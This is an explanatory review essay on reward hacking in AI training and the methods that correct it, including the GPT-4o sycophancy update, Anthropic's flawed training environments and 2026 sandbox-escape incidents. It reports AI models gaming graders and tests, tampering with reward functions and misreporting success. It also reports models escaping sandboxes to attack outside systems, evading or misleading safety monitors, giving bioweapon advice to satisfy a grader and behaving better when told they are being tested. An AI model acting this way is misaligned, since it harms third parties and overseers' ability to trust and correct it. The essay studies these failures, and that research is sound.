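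Designers can use this to collect an unwanted behaviour in one part of the network and then delete that part. Suppose a model's log-odds of cheating are a + b, with a = −4 and b = 0, so it cheats about 2 percent of the time. A flawed reward raises the log-odds to 4, so the model cheats about 98 percent of the time. The designers then delete b.

| Training | Final a | Final b | Cheating after b is gone |
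|---|---|---|---|
| All cheating updates both parameters | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| Half the cheating is labelled and updates only b | −1.3 | 5.3 | 21% |
| All the cheating is labelled and updates only b | −4 | 8 | 2% |

The middle row shows why routing can be better than discarding bad examples. If the designers discarded the labelled half, the model would still learn from the unlabelled half to cheat 98 percent of the time, only more slowly. With routing, b has already learned much of the cheating, which leaves less for a to learn.

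Cloud and colleagues found signs of this absorption in real networks. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed one word, "California", to one position in its internal activity. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" ended up there too, without being routed. In another experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from those that mentioned trees or forests. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of that knowledge than discarding the labelled stories and training from scratch, but it also made the model worse at the other stories. When all of the tree and forest stories were labelled, discarding them and training from scratch was the most robust method.

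Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to part of the study's largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters. They deleted that part and trained the model a little more to repair the damage, then tried to restore the lost knowledge by training on two biology texts. The loss on other biology texts remained 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for general text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation barely changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

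Cloud and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in a grid of 25 squares, where an agent was meant to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The designers could see which one it had reached in only some episodes. Routing sent updates from those episodes to separate diamond and ghost modules. With the ghost module switched off, an agent trained with 5 percent of squares under observation did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. This worked partly because the diamond module could act sensibly by itself, which they acknowledge is not true of modules in general.

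In all these experiments, the designers labelled what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests an improved version with some labels wrong. This version removed one language from a bilingual model, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and damaged other knowledge less than filtering did.

### Routing reward hacking

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to models that cheat on their training tasks. They added two sets of neurons to Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and trained it on the *Countdown-Code* puzzles. A monitor flagged one of the three known kinds of cheating and missed the other two. Flagged attempts updated only the "forget" neurons, at double strength, while all other attempts updated both sets. The monitor did not affect the reward. To keep the model working after the forget neurons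 were deleted, they also trained it on separate programming problems with those neurons switched off.

Before the deletion, the model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38 percent of attempts; afterwards, cheating of all kinds was close to zero. In a version where cheating was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than at the start. By comparison, penalizing flagged attempts left cheating at about 26 percent, and training both sets of neurons on everything left it at about 22 percent. Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat during training, reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

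A hidden test confirmed that the improvement extended to kinds of cheating the monitor could not detect. This may be partly because those kinds never became common in training. The model was already earning the reward through detectable cheating, so other kinds would have added little. In some of six smaller environments, undetectable cheating did occur throughout training, and removing the forget neurons still suppressed it. Ward and colleagues have only weak evidence about why.

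They also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate records of stronger models doing programming tasks. Half the records contained reward hacking, and a fifth of those had labels. On 99 new tasks, with a prompt that explicitly asked for hacks, the routed model never hacked. The untrained model hacked on about 30 percent of the tasks, as did a model trained with every hacking record removed. Without that prompt, most of the models rarely hacked, and routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run, and a model that doesn't hack when the prompt asks for it is also failing to follow an instruction.

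Routing can remove useful skills if the model learns them in the forget neurons. It also fails if the model cheats on every attempt, because then there is no honest work to reinforce. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which penalties work badly, so their comparison doesn't show how often developers would need routing. The monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules, not the AI judges that developers might use.

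Two other methods alter the update. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts gradients to directions associated with clean training. This delayed, rather than prevented, the use of shortcuts in mathematics problems. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) finds that reward models tend to be more accurate in regions where small parameter changes have little effect, so it steers training towards them. This kept a model from exploiting an AI judge of mathematics answers. Like MONA, which blocks credit from passing back to earlier actions, these methods improve behaviour by departing from the plain gradient of the reward.

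### Training against every plausible reward

Gradient routing needs somebody to label at least some of the bad behaviour. The method that Liu and colleagues developed needs no such labels. It starts from a trusted policy, a proxy and an estimate of how well the proxy tracks the true reward, then solves this problem:

maximize over π: the minimum over R of J(π, R)

J(π, R) is the average reward that policy π earns under reward R. The minimum covers every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r in the situations that the trusted policy visits. These rewards must also share a fixed average and spread. Liu and colleagues worked out the minimum exactly, so training can maximize a single expression, up to constants that don't affect the choice of policy:

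r·P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the number of standard deviations by which the new policy's average proxy reward exceeds the trusted policy's, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. A weaker correlation gives less weight to the proxy and more to the penalty for moving away from the trusted policy. The penalty subtracts P² from χ², so it leaves out the part of the movement that the proxy accounts for.

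In the three-answer example, where the correlation is 0.86, only two rewards meet these conditions. One is the true value. The other gives about 0.71 to an honest answer, 2.12 to a cheating answer and 0.05 to a failed one. The policy with the best worst-case result across these two rewards answers honestly 88 percent of the time and cheats 12 percent of the time. That is better than the 77 percent peak in the earlier table, and the designers don't have to know when to stop. The estimate of r doesn't have to be accurate here either, since any positive value up to 0.99 leads to the same policy. Some cheating remains because the method has no information that cheating is wrong, and one of the two plausible rewards gives it a high score.

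Liu and colleagues tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks (traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin), a small world in which an agent waters tomatoes, and a language-model task with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. Agents trained only on the proxy. The method achieved better worst-case reward than earlier methods, but its true reward was only competitive with theirs, not consistently better. Part of its advantage came from more accurate estimates of how far a policy had moved, since better estimates also helped the earlier method that penalized distance.

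A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designers can list. It did best when the worst-case reward was built from those features. The researchers then evaluated both versions with features missing from the proxy, such as the political damage from pandemic restrictions. The second version lost much of its advantage, while the general version lost little. The second version can still help designers repair the proxy, because the weights in its worst-case reward show which features a policy could most easily sacrifice.

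Liu and colleagues tried several values of r for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They know of no principled way to choose r when the true reward is hidden.

### Ten faults with existing tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the widest test of corrective training in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to correct ten known faults. The agents tried to correct these faults in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, each chosen because it had plenty of room to improve.

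Five agents worked on a fault at the same time for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single processor, saw its scores and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and most methods trained the small model on its own outputs.

Each agent optimized three to five public benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was the share of the gap between the original result and a perfect one that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the best result for each fault:

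| Fault | What the model did | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stated something it knew to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in data it was processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape its writing | 60% |
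| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it didn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These percentages are from the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing. Tests the agents never saw provide stronger evidence. For all ten faults, the top method also improved scores on a held-out benchmark from a different setting or set of scenarios. Chen and colleagues then tested the corrected models with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations and talks to the model for up to five turns. The corrected models behaved better on almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7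 times as large.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When the agents optimized only one test of prompt injection, their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the result worse on the other. Three teams that each optimized a single jailbreak test did similarly poorly on the tests they had not used. Optimizing one test also favoured models that refused too much. On one of the jailbreak tests, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 80 percent of the gap, while those that passed closed 29 percent.

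Even with several benchmarks, differences in score mattered less above a certain point. Chen and colleagues ranked all the methods for two of the faults and audited some at different ranks. Nearly all of the improvement in the audits came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking.

### Human ideas and side effects

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that human researchers closed 20 percent of the gap for deception.

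The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of so many noisy scores tends to overstate how well a method works. The result is good evidence that cheap, repeated experiments can find effective corrections, but weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas than people.

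The agents were also optimizing a score, and Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method.

The corrections also had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. Yet instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every drop passed the check because, with 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The drops are unlikely to be chance, since if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand. Mathematics scores also fell by 10 points in the model corrected for reward hacking.

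In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so this is weaker evidence of a general improvement than the held-out results on small models.

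The agents could make such quick progress because people had already defined each fault and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to faults without good tests. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the research agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The danger is greatest where people cannot reliably check the work, because an agent's mistakes can then look like progress.

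### Rewarding a model for stopping

Anthropic tested corrective training on a much more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, after incidents in which its models gained access to outside systems. One of the faults it investigated was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

The correction used alignment environments, which are reinforcement-learning tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. For example, developers make an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model earns the reward only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. This corrects the reward, because the model can no longer earn it by pressing on.

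Anthropic started from a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of these environments. It then compared that copy with the finished Mythos 5 in 12 simulated scenarios. An AI grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with lower scores better:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
| Finished Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
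| Trained with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

The finished model had also improved since the midpoint, so the fair comparison is between 4.1 and 2.8. Anthropic had not been closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained Mythos 5, and the test scenarios were not part of training. The improvement therefore suggests that learning to respect obstacles also reduced a related fault. But the evidence comes from one model and a simulated test, and an average of 2.8 can still include serious cases.

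The same techniques had been available earlier. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early alignment environments and another without them. It released the second, which also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found that version more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic's alignment tests at the time showed only a small difference between the versions, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

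## Evidence from production training and deployed models

Companies that train commercial models rarely change one thing at a time, so their records are harder to interpret than those of a controlled experiment. But those records come from very large training runs and from models that people later used.

### Approval as a reward

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

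OpenAI's May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explained what had happened. The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

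A new signal can have this effect even if the old one is as good as before. As an invented example, suppose the primary grader scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the scores based on users' clicks are 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks have weight w and the primary grader has weight 1 − w, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.2w overall and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. At w = 0.5 the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher, and training reinforces it as readily as it previously reinforced the frank one. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

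OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. The user trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was a poor way to find the reward's faults. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the favourable test and trial results.

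This was a failure of the scoring link in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up button in particular caused the failure, because OpenAI called its account an early assessment and thought each change might have contributed.

### Repairing the environments at Anthropic

Anthropic trains its Claude models in many RL environments, each a task with its own grader. Anthropic's statement *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes in unusual detail what went wrong with these environments.

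In February 2026, during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments did mention a reviewer, but the model had started writing these notes on tasks that didn't. It also gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments to prevent the model from learning them again.

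A reward for honesty could fail in this way. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and the grader gives credit for each wrong answer that comes with a warning. A model that attaches the same warning to all 100 answers gets full marks, but the warnings don't help readers tell which 20 are wrong. A penalty for needless warnings would help if the grader could identify them. The episode gives some reason to doubt that developers can train faults away, because the reward that the model gamed was itself meant to improve its behaviour.

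Anthropic had been building tools to monitor its training environments since Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model whose reward hacking the company detected only late in training. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, partly because a person had to judge each one the tools flagged. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is considering.

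In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system around them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after fixing them. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so only some of the flagged environments had a hackable reward. The share of training that took place in the flagged environments may also have been different from their share of the mix. Even so, one in ten is a lot for a developer that had been looking for such faults for more than a year. Some flawed environments stayed in use too long because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the tools missed others.

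### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

To find out what these repairs might have prevented, Anthropic trained a large Opus-class model on 80 of its real environments. It chose ones that a model had hacked in at least one production run or that its reviewers had found hackable.

The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. The company tested it in simulations where another language model made up the outcome of every action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, the isolated area it was supposed to work in, and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It would tamper with its own reward function and give advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It also tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task.

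The original model and several released Claude models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. That comparison makes this result the best evidence from a production setting that hackable rewards can cause much wider misconduct. It fits Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which learning to cheat also led to deception and sabotage.

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where flawed environments are a minority and their effect competes with that of the many others that reward honest work. Training several copies of the model with flawed environments making up 1, 10 and 50 percent of the mix would show what share of them is enough to produce the worst behaviour, and whether the harm grows steadily or appears suddenly, as it did for some of the larger agents in Pan and colleagues' simulations.

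### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in a sandbox meant to be offline. Agents escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

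OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on September 9, added a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test, and the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

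The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident in late July. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, by Stokel-Walker, reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' protective filters to measure their full abilities, so the conditions were unlike those of public use.

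The four Anthropic incidents look alike from outside, but the models seem to have gone wrong for different reasons. Anthropic investigated by replaying the transcripts from key moments, sometimes with the evidence altered:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. Making the signs of reality clearer had little effect on what it did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
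- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It acted against the target in about 69 percent of replays. Further evidence that the company was real left this almost unchanged, whereas a notice that access was not permitted cut it to about 23 percent. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.
- An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, although it carried on in most replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky.
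- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abort the task. A fault in the testing software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times, but also went on to attack outside systems.

The model's own account of its reasons was unreliable. In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently believed the targets were part of a simulation, but in September it withdrew that claim as too strong. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding events, they were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. The model's reasoning also misled an AI monitor, which flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not.

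The incidents changed Anthropic's view of its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

### A habit that did not grow during training

A simple explanation of the Mythos 5 incident would be that flawed rewards had taught the model to reason its way past inconvenient facts. If so, such reasoning should have become more common as reinforcement learning went on. Anthropic checked this with an AI classifier, which flagged training episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the constraint. The share of episodes flagged was:

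| Model | Early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The rate fell in two models and stayed roughly level in the other three. In separate simulated tests, Opus 5's average score improved from about 4.4 to about 1.7 during reinforcement learning, on a scale where 1 is best. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. Its results are evidence against the idea that reward alone taught the model to reason this way.

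The rewards may still have contributed. In the flagged episodes from Mythos 5, the most common form of biased reasoning, at 42 percent, was arguing that the tests would not check for a violation. Another 16 percent involved guessing what the answer key contained. Both are close to what Cotra meant by playing the training game, although together they made up only about 1 or 2 percent of all training episodes.

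A flat average could also hide opposite trends if flawed environments strengthened the habit and sound ones weakened it. A policy gradient leaves a habit roughly unchanged if it appears equally often in successful and failed attempts. In that case, biased reasoning could have come from an earlier stage of training and persisted because the rewards did not discourage it. The classifier could assess only the reasoning that a model wrote down, and it found nothing in training as severe as the incident itself.

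One of the rarer forms suggests a failure of carry-over. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the website or application was fake. Most of these cases came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no available solution. The model was right that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Like the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, this assumption would have been reliable in training and wrong elsewhere, and the training score would not have shown the difference.

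The company suspects, however, that reward hacking is the main cause of attempts to escape a sandbox, though it has not confirmed this. Alignment environments reduced biased reasoning, but that doesn't establish what caused it, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. In its August statement, Anthropic said that flawed environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment, but denied that cheating in training was the sole cause of the incidents.

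### Measured rates of cheating

Incidents show that something can happen but not how often it does. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports on cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. The task involves hacking, but only within a defined scope. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope, or does something that the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. None of the prompts asked for cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

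| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance could shift each figure by 2 or 3 percentage points, so the order of each company's models means little. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. This is reasonable, but five models from two developers are too few to rule out a trend.

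The rates are minimums, because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some attempts. Asking the models about their own cheating did not help much. They described it as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. In one test that a misconfiguration had made impossible, a model tried so persistently to reach the institute's evaluation systems that it set off a security alert. Rogero suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, which is consistent with this case and the early Opus 4.6 incident.

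Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests agents on more ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds results for several other models:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
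| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are quite uncertain, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The exact order of the leading models is therefore in doubt, but an error of that size could not explain the gap between 4.1 and 62.8 percent. Newer models also did much better than older ones from the same developer. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent for Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5, and every Gemini 4 model scored below 20 percent. These figures are some evidence that cheating is not an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning. They do not show which change reduced it, since successive models differ in much more than the quality of their rewards.

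Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. That might be carelessness as much as reward hacking. The test also shares no models with AISI's results, so the difference between 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the models improved.

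The same model can look safe in one test and worrying in another. In simulations that Anthropic built after the incidents, Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape its sandbox during ordinary technical work, while Mythos 5 tried in 59 percent of runs. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, however, Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. An AI auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour in the exercises, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

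Cheating can be hard to recognize, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable exploits in a well-known set of terminal and coding tasks. A program can then identify a hack without a human or AI judge. The benchmark also tests whether a warning in the prompt prevents exploits the warning does not cover.

Records of real use avoid the artificiality of tests but are harder to score. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 percent contained a severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In a milder example of overselling, an agent removed a failing test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really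 bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and an AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be turned into a rate because the number of sessions that went well is unknown.

### Telling the model that it is a test

All the test results depend on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) checked this with a honeypot, a task that deliberately offers a tempting shortcut. One version of the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

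| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four fifths. If a model reacts the same way when it only suspects a test, its published cheating rate will be lower than its rate in real use. The finding also resembles the growing grader gap during o3's training, because in both cases behaviour depended on what a model had learned about who was judging it and how.

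The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The extra line may also have worked as a hint. A model told that somebody is measuring its behaviour could reasonably infer that how it completes the task matters, and so take more care to do what the designers meant. Comparing the line with a plain request to respect the purpose of the task would help separate the two explanations.

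Other results in the same post give more reason for caution about low scores. On a broader set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, although the two models had the same score on Gray Swan's test. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also hard to spot. At first peralice thought the grader was raising false alarms, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, but then found that the numbers in them differed from those in the code in ways that changed what the solutions did.

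Developers measure whether models are aware of being tested, but the effects of that awareness are less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, the counterpart of Fable 5.2. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, one can't say how much of the fall in cheating between generations comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

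### Tracing an act back to its cause

Comparing what a model did with what its designers wanted is enough to show that a proxy has failed, without a control group. The GPT-4o update, the environments that Anthropic had to repair and the results from AISI all show such failures. The differences between models in Gray Swan's results are large enough to make it likely that effort lowers the rate, even allowing for some recognition of tests. Explaining a particular act is much harder, because it requires knowing what the same model would have done if one part of its training had been different.

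Exact credit doesn't identify the examples and rewards that made an act likely, which is what an investigator needs to know. Backpropagation only traces a score back to the parameters. Each update also starts from the parameters left by earlier updates, so removing one environment from the early part of a run would change every later update, including those from environments that had nothing wrong with them.

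Sometimes there may be no single cause. In the example with frank and flattering answers, suppose that clicks start with zero weight and that two separate changes to training each raise the weight by 0.25. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins, but together they raise the weight to 0.5 and the flattering answer wins. OpenAI reported that each part of its update had looked beneficial on its own, which is consistent with this kind of interaction.

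The direct test is to train the model again without the suspected part. Anthropic did the reverse when it trained a model with 80 flawed environments, adding the suspected cause instead of removing it. That experiment shows that reward hacking can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in July. Repeating a full production run is expensive, and two runs differ somewhat by chance, so a small effect could take several repetitions to detect. Anthropic has given METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the incidents. The investigation may settle what the models did and what they appeared to know, but transcripts of the finished models cannot show how a differently trained Mythos 5 would have behaved.
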